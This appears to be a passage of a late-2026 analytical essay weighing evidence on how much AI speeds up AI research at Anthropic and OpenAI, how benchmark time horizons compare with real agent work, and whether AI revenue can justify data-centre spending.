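People find it hard to estimate how long a job would have taken without AI. In an early 2025 experiment by METR, people overestimated AI's effect on the time they spent by 40 percentage points on average, according to METR's later report on a survey of AI users (METR, 2026). METR's own staff, who knew about such results, gave the lowest estimates of any group in that survey. In May, METR (2026) reviewed a staff survey that Anthropic had used in a risk report. It concluded that the answers provided little evidence about the overall level of risk, partly because of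 the sample size and how Anthropic framed the questions.

Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* offers a way to test claims that AI has multiplied staff productivity. If AI made staff four times as productive, Anthropic should be just as happy with technical staff who had no AI but did everything, including meetings and thinking, four times as fast. According to the essay, it is very unlikely that Anthropic's AI was that valuable. By the same test, a twelvefold gain would have to be worth as much as having staff who did a twelve-hour day's work in an hour.

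Part of the reported gain is probably extra, less valuable work. One Anthropic researcher told METR that people could give Claude ten ideas and see what worked. Without AI, that researcher would presumably have tested the most promising idea first, so the other nine are probably less useful on average. Ten times as many experiments would then produce less than ten times as many useful findings.

The same problem arises with code. Anthropic's staff merged eight times as much code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as they had between 2021 and 2024. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, since it measures quantity rather than quality. Kwa (2026), at METR, calculated that each researcher's total output had more than doubled, assuming that the new code was as good and as concise as the old. Some of his colleagues disagree with the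 calculation.

Research also needs compute. Kwa guesses that Anthropic's overall pace would double only if its researchers became about 3.5 times as productive. The Cobb-Douglas formula gives nearly the same figure if compute stays fixed, since 3.5^0.55 is about 2.0. In the same formula, a twelvefold rise in labour would make progress 3.9 times as fast.

The effect could be smaller still, because Cobb-Douglas assumes that a lab can replace compute with labour fairly easily. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* also considers cases in which it can't. How easily one can replace the other is called the elasticity of substitution, which is 1 in Cobb-Douglas. If it is 0.5, the formula becomes:

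rate of progress = 1 / (0.55/L + 0.45/K)

With compute fixed, twelve times the labour makes progress 2.0 times as fast. Even unlimited labour would make it only 2.2 times as fast, because the supply of chips would still limit progress. A real twelvefold gain for staff could therefore be consistent with METR's doubling, even if the polls don't exaggerate. The elasticity of 0.5 is only an example, and nobody has measured it well enough to rule out much higher or lower values.

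The elasticity also determines how much a further gain in productivity would speed up progress. If staff went from six to twelve times their old output, as they report having done within a few months, progress would speed up by 46% under Cobb-Douglas but by only 9% with an elasticity of 0.5. An outsider couldn't tell from the staff's answers alone which had happened.

### How much of the research does AI lead?

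Anthropic also publishes an index of how much of its AI research and development Claude does, using Epoch AI's scale of automation levels. The share that Claude leads rose from less than 1% in February 2026 to 26% in August. According to Engadget's *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*, Claude leads a task if it can complete most of it from a general instruction while a person supervises. In more than 90% of the work, including the share it leads, Claude at least does large chunks under close direction. None of the work Anthropic measured is fully autonomous. Ghaffary reports in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* that more than 30,000 agents were working on research and engineering at any one time in August.

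The 26% figure on its own implies a modest speed-up. If Claude did that share of the work without taking up anyone's time, and people spent the time saved on the other 74%, all the work would get done 1.35 times as fast. Supervising Claude would reduce the gain, while its help with the rest of the work would add to it.

Forecasts based on the index depend heavily on the curve assumed. Zvi quotes an extrapolation by Benjamin Todd in which Claude leads Anthropic's research by mid-2027 and plausibly does nearly all of it by the end of that year. The share would reach 51% in February 2027 if it kept rising by 25 percentage points every six months, but 92% if its logit kept rising at its current pace. Two measurements six months apart can't show which curve is right, and the tasks that people still lead may be the hardest to hand over.

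OpenAI describes a similar change in how its researchers work. Its *Research acceleration* (2026), published in September, sets out the company's aim of building an automated AI researcher. Willison (2026) calls a chart of the median researcher's day the best illustration of how coding agents took off at the company in 2026. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*, notes that on the same weekend Jakub Pachocki called for a voluntary slowdown and mandatory safety rules.

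OpenAI's released models show a smaller acceleration than METR found at Anthropic. On Epoch's index, they gained about 11 points a year between o1 (142.7, December 2024) and GPT-5 (150, August 2025), then about 15 points a year between GPT-5 and GPT-6 Astra (166, September 2026). The second rate is about a third higher than the first and close to the trend of 14 points a year for reasoning models from all companies. But an error of two points in GPT-5's score would remove most of the difference between the two rates or double it. OpenAI's unreleased models could also be improving faster, as Anthropic's seem to be.

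### Could the speed-up continue?

METR looked at whether limits on algorithmic progress, training compute, compute for experiments or data would seriously slow Anthropic over the following 12 months, and found no evidence that they would. It isn't confident about this, because its view of these limits changed several times as Anthropic supplied more detail, and Anthropic redacted the analysis. METR also saw signs that some growth rates had recently risen further. Rodriguez reports that METR couldn't rule out much faster progress within six months.

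The formulas above are compatible with a year without a serious compute shortage. Anthropic can avoid running out of compute by buying more, as it has so far, and the elasticity of substitution matters most when a lab can no longer do that. METR's finding therefore supports a forecast of continued rapid progress through most of 2027 if spending keeps growing, but it is much weaker evidence about what AI could do on a fixed budget.

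Anthropic has its own threshold for acceleration, which is two years of progress in one because of AI. Reaching it is supposed to trigger stronger security and closer monitoring of the company's AI development. In August, Anthropic said its progress had sped up by less than a factor of two. METR's estimate from Anthropic's private benchmark scores was 1.97, with a confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8, so the scores could not show whether the company had reached the threshold. In early November, Anthropic told prospective investors that it might imminently reach it, and a later filing said it had, partly on the basis of what it expected from its next models.

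## How far do test scores overstate real work?

The scores behind METR's estimate for Anthropic come from tidy tasks that a computer or a language model can mark. In November 2026, OpenAI published figures on messier work, the everyday tasks its own researchers give to coding agents. OpenAI estimates that in October its agents completed 46% of the tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the rate rose from 13% to 35%. Despite this rapid improvement, the agents still failed at more than half of the tasks in both groups.

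### How OpenAI's agents do on OpenAI's own work

Real work has no answer key, so for its September report OpenAI had an AI classifier judge whether each task had succeeded. The report also used an estimate of how long each task would have taken a person. It left out tasks with an uncertain outcome, which would make the success rates too high if agents fail more often on those. People had stepped in at least once in more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks. OpenAI updated the method in November, and the new figures are for tasks that agents completed on their own.

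Success also varies widely with the kind of work. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* and *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), from the Russian technology site iXBT, give more of the November figures. Some of the table's broader categories may overlap with narrower ones.

| Kind of work | Tasks agents completed on their own |
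|---|---|
| Monitoring training runs | 79% |
| Answering technical questions | 72% |
| Communication | 69% |
| Analysis | 58% |
| Building research infrastructure | 43% |
| Launching training runs | 35% |
| Building environments to train and evaluate models | 29% |
| Writing code for systems that run finished models | 25% |

The success rates in the top and bottom rows differ by 54 percentage points, while the rate for tasks of four to eight hours is only 11 points lower than for tasks of two to four hours. Task length is therefore a poor guide to whether an agent will manage a particular job at OpenAI, even though METR's time horizon is based on it.

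In September OpenAI announced that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", which it defined as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. A month later OpenAI's agents were failing at about two thirds of tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. These are consistent, because the definition allows for human direction and doesn't specify a success rate. But someone who read only the announcement would probably expect the system to be more reliable than it is.

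An agent that fails half the time can still be very useful. Suppose a task would take a researcher three hours, and giving instructions and checking the result takes 20 minutes. If the agent succeeds 46% of the time and the researcher redoes the failed tasks from scratch, the average time falls to just under two hours. Delegating saves time as long as instructions and checking take less than about 1 hour 23 minutes. TechRadar reports that apparently finished work sometimes needs substantial correction, which could push the time past that limit.

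In a survey of OpenAI's researchers, the median answer was that they would give up 40% of their team's staff, or 30% of its computing power, to keep the agents for three months. Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad de las tareas de investigación* (2026) describes a smaller poll in which 27 of 28 researchers preferred the newest internal model to a mid-career engineer equipped with a model from 2024. But researchers also complained that agents lack "research taste", the ability to tell which ideas are worth pursuing. They credited people with all the main ideas behind GPT-6 Astra, though some of those behind GPT-6.2 Astra came from conversations with OpenAI's coding agent, Codex.

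### Ramez Naam's case against the graphs

In *The Real World vs the Graphs*, the technology writer Ramez Naam uses figures of this kind to argue that benchmarks badly mislead people about AI. He calculates that agents doing real work at OpenAI complete tasks of about 16 minutes 80% of the time. That figure includes an upward adjustment for ambiguous or impossible tasks and for faulty tools. The equivalent figure for Google, which published a similar chart for a single period, is about nine minutes.

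Naam compares these with estimates based on the ECI, using the rule that five points correspond to a doubling of the time horizon. The estimates are roughly nine hours at OpenAI and six hours at Google, which are 33 and 41 times as long as the real horizons. The original forecast in *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario in which AI soon takes over AI research, was more than 100 times too high.

A 33-fold gap is about five doublings. If horizons on real work doubled every four months, as they recently have on METR's tasks, they would reach the benchmark's present level in about 20 months, a fairly short delay for a ten-year forecast. Naam's more important claim is that horizons on real work are growing much more slowly. He finds that OpenAI's 80% horizon fell further behind both METR's trend and *AI 2027* between June and October. Google's single chart can't show whether the same is happening there.

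The benchmark side of the comparison is also partly an extrapolation, because nobody has measured the nine hours that Naam compares with OpenAI's 16 minutes. The longest 80% horizon on the METR chart he reproduces is four hours, for Claude Mythos Preview.

### How much of the gap is real?

Some of the overstatement comes from the choice of success threshold. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* gives that model a time horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes at 50% success but only 27 minutes at 80%. The same model can look almost eleven times weaker on the same test under the stricter standard.

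OpenAI's October success rates allow a rough estimate of both the 80% and 50% horizons. The estimate assumes typical task lengths of 2.8 hours in the shorter band and 5.7 hours in the longer one, and draws a logistic curve like METR's through the two success rates. The curve puts the 80% horizon at 16 minutes, close to Naam's figure, and the 50% horizon at 2 hours 13 minutes. On METR's tasks, 50% horizons are typically four to six times as long as 80% horizons, so nine hours at 80% would correspond to 35 to 53 hours at 50%. The gap is therefore about 16- to 24-fold at the 50% threshold, compared with 33-fold at 80%.

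The largest correction depends on whose working time people count. METR bases its time horizons on how long tasks take capable people who are new to a project. On METR's own code, such newcomers took 5 to 18 times as long as the regular maintainers. Naam accepts that experts may be up to ten times faster and replies, correctly, that the gaps are bigger than that. But a tenfold correction would shrink OpenAI's gap from 33-fold to about threefold, which equals seven months of progress at the recent pace METR measured.

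At the 50% threshold, a fivefold correction would leave a three- to fivefold gap, and an 18-fold correction would leave almost none. But these corrections are right only if OpenAI's time estimates are for its own experts. OpenAI's September report describes them only as the time a human would take. If the classifier estimated the time an ordinary programmer would take, most of the gap remains.

Impossible tasks can substantially shorten an agent's measured time horizon. Benchmark designers try to make sure that every task has a solution, but a researcher may ask for something that can't be done, or leave out a detail the agent needs. If 10% of the tasks in OpenAI's data were impossible as written, an agent would have to complete 89% of the others to succeed at 80% overall. With a curve as flat as October's, this alone would divide the 80% horizon by nearly three, but the 50% horizon by only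 1.4. Naam tries to adjust for this problem and finds that doing so makes little difference to his conclusions.

Researchers also choose what to delegate, which can bias the success rate in either direction. They may keep the hardest work for themselves, in which case agents would succeed less often on the full range of a researcher's work than the published rate suggests. As agents improve, researchers may trust them with harder tasks. If a fifth of the tasks shifted from monitoring training runs to writing code for running models, the overall success rate would fall by about 11 points even if the agents stayed the same. OpenAI warns that such shifts may explain part of the improvement since March.

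These corrections can't be added up precisely, but they make a several-fold gap more plausible than a 33-fold one. Some gap is still likely. OpenAI itself found that its models do worse on tasks from employees than on METR's original tasks, according to Newsroom America.

### Is the gap widening?

The same rough method gives horizons for March as well as October.

| Success rate | Horizon in March 2026 | Horizon in October 2026 | Growth | Implied doubling time |
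|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 51 minutes | 2 hours 13 minutes | 2.6-fold | 5 months |
| 80% | 13 minutes | 16 minutes | 1.3-fold | 19 months |

Naam looks right at the 80% success threshold, where agents at OpenAI have hardly advanced. At the 50% threshold, they are improving almost as fast as models do on METR's tests, where a four-month doubling time would have produced 3.4-fold growth over the same seven months. Agents have become much better at long tasks but not much more dependable on short ones.

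The 80% result is sensitive to small changes in the data. If March's success rate on the longer tasks had been 12% instead of 13%, the calculation would give an 80% horizon of 17 minutes that month and no growth since. If it had been 14%, the horizon would have been nine minutes and would have nearly doubled by October. The same changes would move March's 50% horizon only between 43 and 58 minutes. Naam's 80% estimate deserves more weight because he uses monthly figures for several task lengths, but the same problem could affect it.

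If the pattern holds, its consequences depend on how serious mistakes are. A researcher who can quickly recognise a bad result benefits from every rise in the 50% horizon. A company that wants software to run unattended needs a success rate well above even 80%, and it has much less reason to expect rapid change, based on OpenAI's figures.

### Tidy tasks and messy ones

METR has always acknowledged that its tasks differ from ordinary work. In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin quotes METR's own list of differences: a computer can score every task, no task involves other people or agents, few require careful use of a limited resource, and few have severe consequences for a single mistake. Witkin concludes that the graph provides almost no evidence about whether AI will replace large numbers of workers.

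METR tried to check how much this matters by rating its tasks for "messiness" on a scale from 0 to 16. The trend was similar for tidier and messier tasks, which is some evidence against Witkin's conclusion. But Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* points out that the average task scored only 3.2 and none scored above 8. METR therefore compared very tidy tasks with fairly tidy ones, whereas writing a good research paper would score between 9 and 15.

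A good specification can also let agents do far more than their horizon implies. *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, an essay by a METR employee, describes agents that wrote a web browser and a compiler (a program that translates code into instructions a computer can run), projects that would have taken a person weeks or months. The results were imperfect but better than most people expected. Such projects suit agents unusually well because existing browsers and compilers show in detail what the program should do, and an agent can test its own work thousands of times.

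MirrorCode, a benchmark from Epoch AI and METR, has agents rebuild real programs from scratch, sometimes for weeks. Some of the programs are tens of thousands of lines long. The best score was 56% in July 2026, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026). Three months later, OpenAI's agents were completing 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks. The percentages measure different things, but together they show that it makes little sense to speak of a single length of task that AI can handle.

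In METR's update of 20 November 2026, Kinniment and colleagues tried to cover more messy work by including longer tasks and open-ended ones relevant to automating AI research. Capability was still growing exponentially on work that a computer can check, but the evidence is thinner for work that needs judgement. METR staff rated recent models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" at such work, although they found none of the models' designs for new AI tests useful. Models had been "clearly below the bar" a year earlier.

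That is real improvement on a task with no automatic marking, though you can't calculate a doubling time from two grades given in words. Matt Putz of METR expects trends on such tasks to stay hard to establish. People have to judge each answer, which is slow, and they may disagree. So METR can say with some confidence that models are improving quickly at work that can be marked automatically, but it can't say how far behind they are on everything else.

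AI and people can also be compared by cost. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes METR's "expenditure horizon", the budget at which an AI agent and a human expert would achieve the same improvement. The agent is better value below that budget, and the expert is better value above it. METR tried this on a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. Volunteers had already cut the training time from about 45 minutes to under two, and METR estimated that each further 1% reduction would cost about $2,500 in human labour.

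Six AI models each had up to $10,000 to spend. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 made no real progress, because their apparent gains were noise. GPT-5.5 cut training time by about 1% and Claude Opus 4.8 by about 1.5%. The models' expenditure horizons ranged from $0 to $3,300, so even the best was worth using only on small budgets. The contest is a hard test, since people had already found the easy improvements. All six models are also older than GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2.

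### Does AI make developers faster?

An agent's success rate doesn't measure whether people get more done with it. METR's trial from early 2025 is the best-known attempt to measure this. In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) recruited 16 developers to work on large software projects they knew well. The developers listed 246 tasks, and the researchers randomly allowed or barred AI use on each one.

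In a METR study, experienced developers working on code they knew well took 19% longer to finish tasks when they used AI (95% confidence interval 2% to 39% longer). They had expected to be 24% faster, and after finishing they still believed they had been 20% faster. They lost time writing prompts, waiting for answers and correcting code that was nearly right. Models with impressive benchmark scores could therefore slow down experts on familiar work, though the study tested only the tools of early 2025.

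METR began a larger trial that August. Developers who had taken part in the first study now finished tasks about 18% faster with AI, and new recruits about 4% faster. Neither result ruled out a small slowdown. The true gains were probably larger, because many developers withheld tasks they didn't want to do without AI, which excluded some of the tasks where AI would have helped most.

This problem gets worse as the tools improve. Developers also began to run several agents at once, which made it unclear how long one task had taken. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) describes changes to its experiments for this reason. The most rigorous evidence about AI and productivity is therefore also the most out of date.

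Surveys are more recent but depend on people's impressions. Between February and April 2026, METR asked 349 technical workers about their gains from AI. They typically said AI made them three times as fast but made their work only 1.4 to 2 times as valuable. The difference probably comes from extra, less valuable work, such as building an attractive dashboard for data they could have read in a table.

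Even the lower figures may be too high. METR looked closely at seven people who reported at least tenfold gains on two or more measures of value. It could inspect the finished work of only two, and was confident that both had exaggerated. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed replied to the survey, and enthusiasts may have been more likely to reply.

### Reliability, experience and paid projects

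A benchmark that gives a model one attempt at each question can hide unreliability. Suppose a model always answers 80 of 100 questions correctly and gets each of the other 20 right 75% of the time. It would score about 95% on a single try, but a customer could depend on it for only 80 of the questions. A customer who tested any of the other 20 just once would usually see a correct answer and have no reason to distrust the next one.

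People become more reliable by learning from their mistakes, but AI models may not. Epoch AI had models play a complicated board game, *Earthborne Rangers*, repeatedly, and in July 2026 it reported little evidence that they improved with experience. If the same is true of office work, a model may need the same correction in its hundredth week as in its first, unless someone writes the lesson into its instructions. One game is a narrow basis for that conclusion, and the latest models came out after Epoch published the result.

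Paid freelance work combines all these difficulties. The Remote Labor Index, which the Center for AI Safety and the company Scale AI launched in October 2025, tests AI agents on 240 real projects in fields such as architecture, video animation and data analysis. Half of them took the original freelancer more than about 11 hours. Human judges decide whether a reasonable client would accept the AI's work. In the first results, the best agent, Manus, succeeded on 2.5% of projects, and GPT-5 on 1.7%.

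GPT-5 had a 50% time horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes at the time. With a typical slope on METR's curve, it should have completed about 20% of 11-hour software tasks. Its actual completion rate on the projects was less than a tenth of that, partly because many of them involved images, video or three-dimensional models instead of code. These first scores are evidence of how far a software benchmark can overstate performance on other work, but they are more than a year old and so a poor guide to how many such projects GPT-6.2 Astra or Claude Fable 5.2 could complete.

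## What has the money bought so far?

Customers are paying far more for AI than they did a year ago, even though agents still fail at much real work. Anthropic took in $33.2 billion in the first nine months of 2026, up from $2.5 billion in the same months of 2025 (Moran, 2026, *Anthropic makes historic $2T debut on Wall Street*). Todd calls revenue his favourite benchmark because it is the hardest to game. Companies are unlikely to keep paying for something they don't find useful.

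### Revenue and losses

OpenAI gave its financial figures to investors in November, and Jin reported them in *OpenAI Continues to Suffer Heavy Losses as Revenue Rises to $10 Billion*. Anthropic had to publish its own before selling shares to the public, and Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books on what it costs to build* gives the results for the first half of the year. Annualised revenue is a recent month's sales multiplied by twelve.

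| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue, April to June 2026 | About $6.7 billion | $11.6 billion |
| Revenue, July to September 2026 | $10 billion | About $17 billion |
| Operating result, April to June | Loss of $10.1 billion (adjusted) | Profit of nearly $1 billion |
| Operating result, July to September | Loss of $10.9 billion (adjusted) | Loss of $567 million |
| Annualised revenue | About $50 billion (end of September) | $81 billion (end of October) |

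OpenAI lost $1.50 for every dollar of revenue in the second quarter and $1.09 in the third, but its total loss grew. Its annualised revenue then hardly moved for two months, according to Fortune's *OpenAI's revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating* (2026).

The gap between the two companies is partly due to accounting. Anthropic counts the full price when a partner such as Amazon sells access to its models, and OpenAI doesn't. Axios's *OpenAI annualized revenue $20 billion less than previously reported* (2026) traces a widely quoted figure of $70 billion for OpenAI to someone applying Anthropic's method. Anthropic's figure at the end of September was $71 billion, so the companies were about level by that method.

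In the spring, Todd asked whether Anthropic could keep growing tenfold a year once it had caught up with OpenAI. So far it hasn't kept up that pace. Its revenue rose about 47% between the second and third quarters, which is equivalent to 4.7-fold a year. The two companies' combined revenue grew at about the same rate, which is also Todd's figure for the leading developers in 2025. Growth has slowed for now from early 2026, when he put it at eightfold a year for those developers.

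Anthropic's costs have grown more slowly than its sales. Its spending on computing fell from 201% of its revenue in the first half of 2025 to 55% a year later, according to The Indian Express' *What Anthropic’s IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues*. The company reported a net loss of $80.7 billion for the first half of 2026, but $72.4 billion of that was an accounting charge. Anthropic had debt that lenders could exchange for shares, and the debt became more valuable as the shares did.

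Anthropic's revenue could also shrink quickly. Muppidi and Hirsch point out in *7 figures to figure out Anthropic’s business* that five customers supplied about a quarter of the revenue in the first nine months of 2026, and many customers can leave at any time.

### How much revenue would repay the data centres?

In *Financing the AI Buildout* (2026), Stijn Van Nieuwerburgh, a finance professor at Columbia Business School, calculates what AI would have to earn to justify the data centres that companies are building in America. He prices a typical 200-megawatt campus at $8.2 billion: $5.6 billion for computing equipment, $2.2 billion for the building and $0.4 billion for extra power infrastructure.

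His October update is the subject of EconoTimes' *Model Puts Mature Revenue Need at $3.55 Trillion for U.S. AI Capacity* (2026). It assumes investment of nearly $9 trillion between 2025 and 2032, equipment that lasts six years, and a return of 10% a year before any borrowing. Half of revenue is left over after running costs. A standard formula gives the yearly payment that returns an investor's money with interest over an asset's life:

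yearly payment = cost × r / (1 − (1 + r)^(−n))

Here r is the return and n is the life in years. At 10% over six years, the annual payment is 23% of the cost, or about $1.4 trillion on $6 trillion of equipment. If the other $3 trillion pays for buildings and power infrastructure that last 20 years, the annual payment on those is 12%, or $0.35 trillion. Only half of revenue is available to cover the total of about $1.73 trillion, so revenue has to be about $3.5 trillion a year, close to Van Nieuwerburgh's result of $3.55 trillion.

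OpenAI and Anthropic together have annualised revenue of about $130 billion. The last column shows how fast this revenue would have to grow to reach each target in six years.

| Assumptions | Revenue needed each year | Growth needed each year |
|---|---|---|
| Central case | $3.55 trillion | 74% |
| A third of revenue left after running costs, instead of half | $5.38 trillion | 86% |
| Equipment lasts three years, instead of six | $5.7 trillion | 88% |

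Growth of 74% a year is much slower than the recent pace of 4.7-fold a year. If that pace continued, revenue would pass $3.55 trillion in early 2029. But growth rates nearly always fall as companies get bigger, and $3.55 trillion is more than a tenth of what the US economy now produces in a year.

The starting figure of $130 billion is also debatable. It leaves out what Google, Microsoft and Meta earn from their own AI, which makes the necessary growth look too high. But only the share of a developer's revenue spent on computing reaches the owners of data centres. Van Nieuwerburgh's target is for facilities in mature operation, so the money doesn't strictly have to arrive by 2032.

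The consulting firm Bain reached a larger worldwide revenue target, $6 trillion a year by 2031, with a much simpler calculation. ITPro's *Here's how AI could pay for itself* explains that cloud companies usually spend about a quarter of their revenue on long-lived assets. Bain expects yearly spending on AI infrastructure to reach $1.5 trillion, and four times that is $6 trillion. Companies don't have to keep to that ratio to make a profit. If AI companies could safely spend half their revenue this way, the target would fall to $3 trillion.

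Bain expects existing kinds of service, such as subscriptions and coding assistants, to bring in at most $1.8 trillion of the target. Most of the rest would come from robots, self-driving vehicles and new products such as drugs and materials. Bain tentatively expects $2.7 trillion, nearly half the target, from these new products, which AI has barely begun to deliver.

### When suppliers pay their customers

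Orders for chips and computing power normally show how much customers want them, but these orders are harder to interpret when the supplier has also given the customer money.

Suppose a chipmaker invests $10 billion in an AI developer, which spends $8 billion of it on the chipmaker's chips. The chipmaker reports $8 billion in sales and the developer reports a successful funding round, although nobody outside the two companies has bought anything. In effect, the chipmaker has exchanged chips and $2 billion in cash for shares. That may be a good investment, but until the developer's own customers pay enough to cover the chips, the sale is evidence of the chipmaker's optimism rather than of demand for AI.

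Such arrangements are common. When Anthropic listed its shares in November, it also sold $26 billion of stock privately. The Korea Times' *Anthropic tops SpaceX with record $2 trillion Nasdaq debut* (2026) lists the buyers as AMD, Broadcom, Google, Micron, Microsoft, Nvidia and TSMC, all of which make chips or sell computing power. Amazon owns nearly 15% of Anthropic and Google about 13%. Anthropic has committed $110 billion to Amazon's cloud service and $111 billion to Google's, according to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic’s New Prospectus Shows Revenue Is Growing Fast*. Amazon, Google and Microsoft also resell Claude, so the same company can be Anthropic's investor, supplier and customer at once.

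How much this matters depends partly on whether a developer's revenue can cover its computing bill. Anthropic spent $8.95 billion on computing and infrastructure in the first half of 2026 and took in $16.3 billion, so it could have paid the bill without investors' money. OpenAI could not have done so in 2025, when it had costs of $34 billion and revenue of $13.07 billion, according to *Anthropic, Adding It Up* by capefearadvisors. Close to half of those costs went to Microsoft, one of OpenAI's largest shareholders. Orders from OpenAI were therefore much weaker evidence of demand than orders from Anthropic.

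The comparison will be less favorable to Anthropic if its growth slows. Anthropic can't cancel about 70% of the $630 billion in computing deals counted in *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* (Tully, 2026). About 80% of its revenue comes from customers who pay by usage, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Boasts $16B In H1 Sales Despite $80.7B Net Loss*. These customers haven't committed to keep buying.

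New data centres can be a misleading sign of demand too. In the March draft of his paper, Van Nieuwerburgh describes how Meta financed Hyperion, a campus costing about $30 billion. Meta sold 80% of the project to the investment firm Blue Owl, and their joint company borrowed $27 billion. Meta will rent the campus on four-year leases and can leave at the end of any of them, though it must then cover part of any loss if the site sells for too little. Meta has paid extra interest to avoid a commitment lasting until 2049, when the debt falls due, so the construction doesn't show that Meta is certain to need the computing power for that long.

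### Use, profits and productivity

About a quarter of US businesses use AI, according to the Census Bureau figures in Fortune's *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (2026). The share is above 60% among computing and publishing firms. Gallup's *How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work* (2026) found that 53% of US employees use AI at work at least a few times a year, but only 16% use it daily. The two surveys are compatible because Gallup's 53% includes people who use AI very rarely and most American businesses are small.

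More companies use AI than see it affect their profits. In McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026*, 37% of companies reported any effect of AI on operating profit, a share that had stopped rising. A company with a tiny saving can answer yes. The question also doesn't measure the size of the effect, so a few firms could be gaining a great deal while the overall share stays flat.

Studies of particular jobs have found clear gains. In *Generative AI at Work* (2025), Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond followed more than 5,000 customer-support agents as their employer introduced an AI assistant. With the assistant, agents resolved 15% more problems an hour on average, and the least experienced gained the most.

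Measured gains are smaller across whole workplaces. Humlum and Vestergaard surveyed 25,000 Danish workers in occupations where chatbots should be useful and linked their answers to official records for *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (2025). Users saved about 3% of their working time, and the researchers found no measurable effect on pay or hours. For *Firm Data on AI* (2026), Yotzov, Barrero, Bloom and colleagues surveyed almost 6,000 executives in four countries. More than 80% of firms reported that AI had no effect on their productivity or employment over the previous three years. All three studies mostly cover models much weaker than those of late 2026, so they are better evidence of how slowly effects spread than of what current models can do at work.

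Even sizeable gains would be hard to see in national statistics. If the 16% of employees who use AI daily each became 15% more productive, and nobody else's productivity changed, output per hour across the economy would rise by 2.4%. Spread over four years, that is 0.6% a year, which normal year-to-year variation could easily hide.

Economists disagree about whether AI's effect on productivity is visible yet. In February 2026 Erik Brynjolfsson estimated in the *Financial Times* that US productivity had grown about 2.7% in 2025, nearly twice its average over the previous decade, and he saw an effect of AI in the figures. In August the bank JP Morgan thought that broad gains "remain elusive", according to *The $30 trillion AI question*, from the news site Emirates 24|7.

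One good year is weak evidence, partly because building data centres adds to economic output whether or not anyone benefits from them. Van Nieuwerburgh's March draft attributes essentially all US growth in the last quarter of 2025 to AI infrastructure. JP Morgan calculated that productivity would have to grow 3% to 5% a year for a decade to justify the share price of Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips. The Congressional Budget Office expects 1.75% a year. Over ten years, output per hour would rise 34% to 63% at the rates JP Morgan calculated, and 19% at the rate the Congressional Budget Office expects.

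### The market fall of autumn 2026

Investors began to lose patience in October. Shares in CoreWeave, Nebius and IREN, which rent out computing power for AI, fell more than 30% that month. The Nasdaq Composite, an index with many technology companies, fell 5.5% on 5 November to about 12% below its October record, according to The Next Web's *AI stocks suffer their biggest sell-off in months* (2026). An index of chip stocks lost a quarter of its value over October and November, and another fall on 4 December took the Nasdaq slightly lower still. Investors worried about debt, about returns on AI spending, and about whether the Democrats' victory in the midterm elections would slow data centre construction.

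Bank of America surveyed 169 fund managers between 6 and 12 November. Those who thought companies were investing too much outnumbered those who thought they were investing too little by a record 38 percentage points, according to Mint's *AI boom euphoria fades*. *Fund Managers Cut Their Tech Overweight by the Most Since 2006* (2026) reports that 52% expected at least one of the big data centre companies to announce a spending cut within six months, and that 16% wanted companies in general to invest more.

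The managers' judgement was about spending, and only 3% of them predicted a recession. As a group, they had made their biggest monthly cut in technology holdings since 2006 but still held more technology shares than their benchmarks called for.

Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November and closed 17% above their offer price, on a day when US indexes hit seven-month lows, according to Stan (2026), in *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price*. The rise is weak evidence of investors' confidence, because banks usually price new shares low enough to rise on the first day. In the economist Jay Ritter's records, the average American listing since 1980 has gained almost a fifth. The company's closing value is better evidence of what investors expected. It was nearly $1.8 trillion, about 22 times Anthropic's annualised revenue, which means buyers were paying mainly for profits they expected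 many years later.

### What share prices can and cannot reveal

In principle, a company's shares are worth the sum of its expected future profits, with later profits counting for less:

value = sum over future years t of (expected profit in year t) / (1 + r)^t

Here r is the yearly return investors demand, which rises with interest rates and perceived risk. Suppose they expect a profit of $100 in ten years. That profit is worth $39 today if they demand 10% a year and $32 if they demand 12%. A rise from 10% to 12% would therefore lower the share price by about a sixth, even if nobody changed their mind about the technology.

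Capability affects this sum only through profit, which it can raise or lower. A better model attracts customers, but if several companies have equally good models, competition can pass most of the benefit to buyers. OpenAI cut its prices in 2026 to win business from Anthropic. Chipmakers can also lose value when AI improves. On 27 January 2025, Nvidia's shares fell 17% after the Chinese company DeepSeek released a strong model it had trained cheaply, and investors feared that developers would need fewer chips.

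In autumn 2026, for example, chip stocks were falling in the same weeks that AI helped prove the Riemann hypothesis and produced proofs of VP ≠ VNP. Theorems bring in no revenue, so investors had little reason to care, and anyone using the Nasdaq to track AI capability would have thought it was declining.

Share prices are more useful as a guide to future funding. People with money at stake study order books, customer contracts and debts closely, and a fall in share prices makes it more expensive for companies to raise money for the next data centre. The survey is therefore a reason to expect investment to grow more slowly, though it contains almost no information about what the next model will be able to do.

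### Three explanations for the gap

The simplest explanation for the gap between spending and returns is that companies have built too much. If so, we should expect some new data centres to be partly empty, the price of renting chips to fall faster than usual, and owners to write down the value of their equipment.

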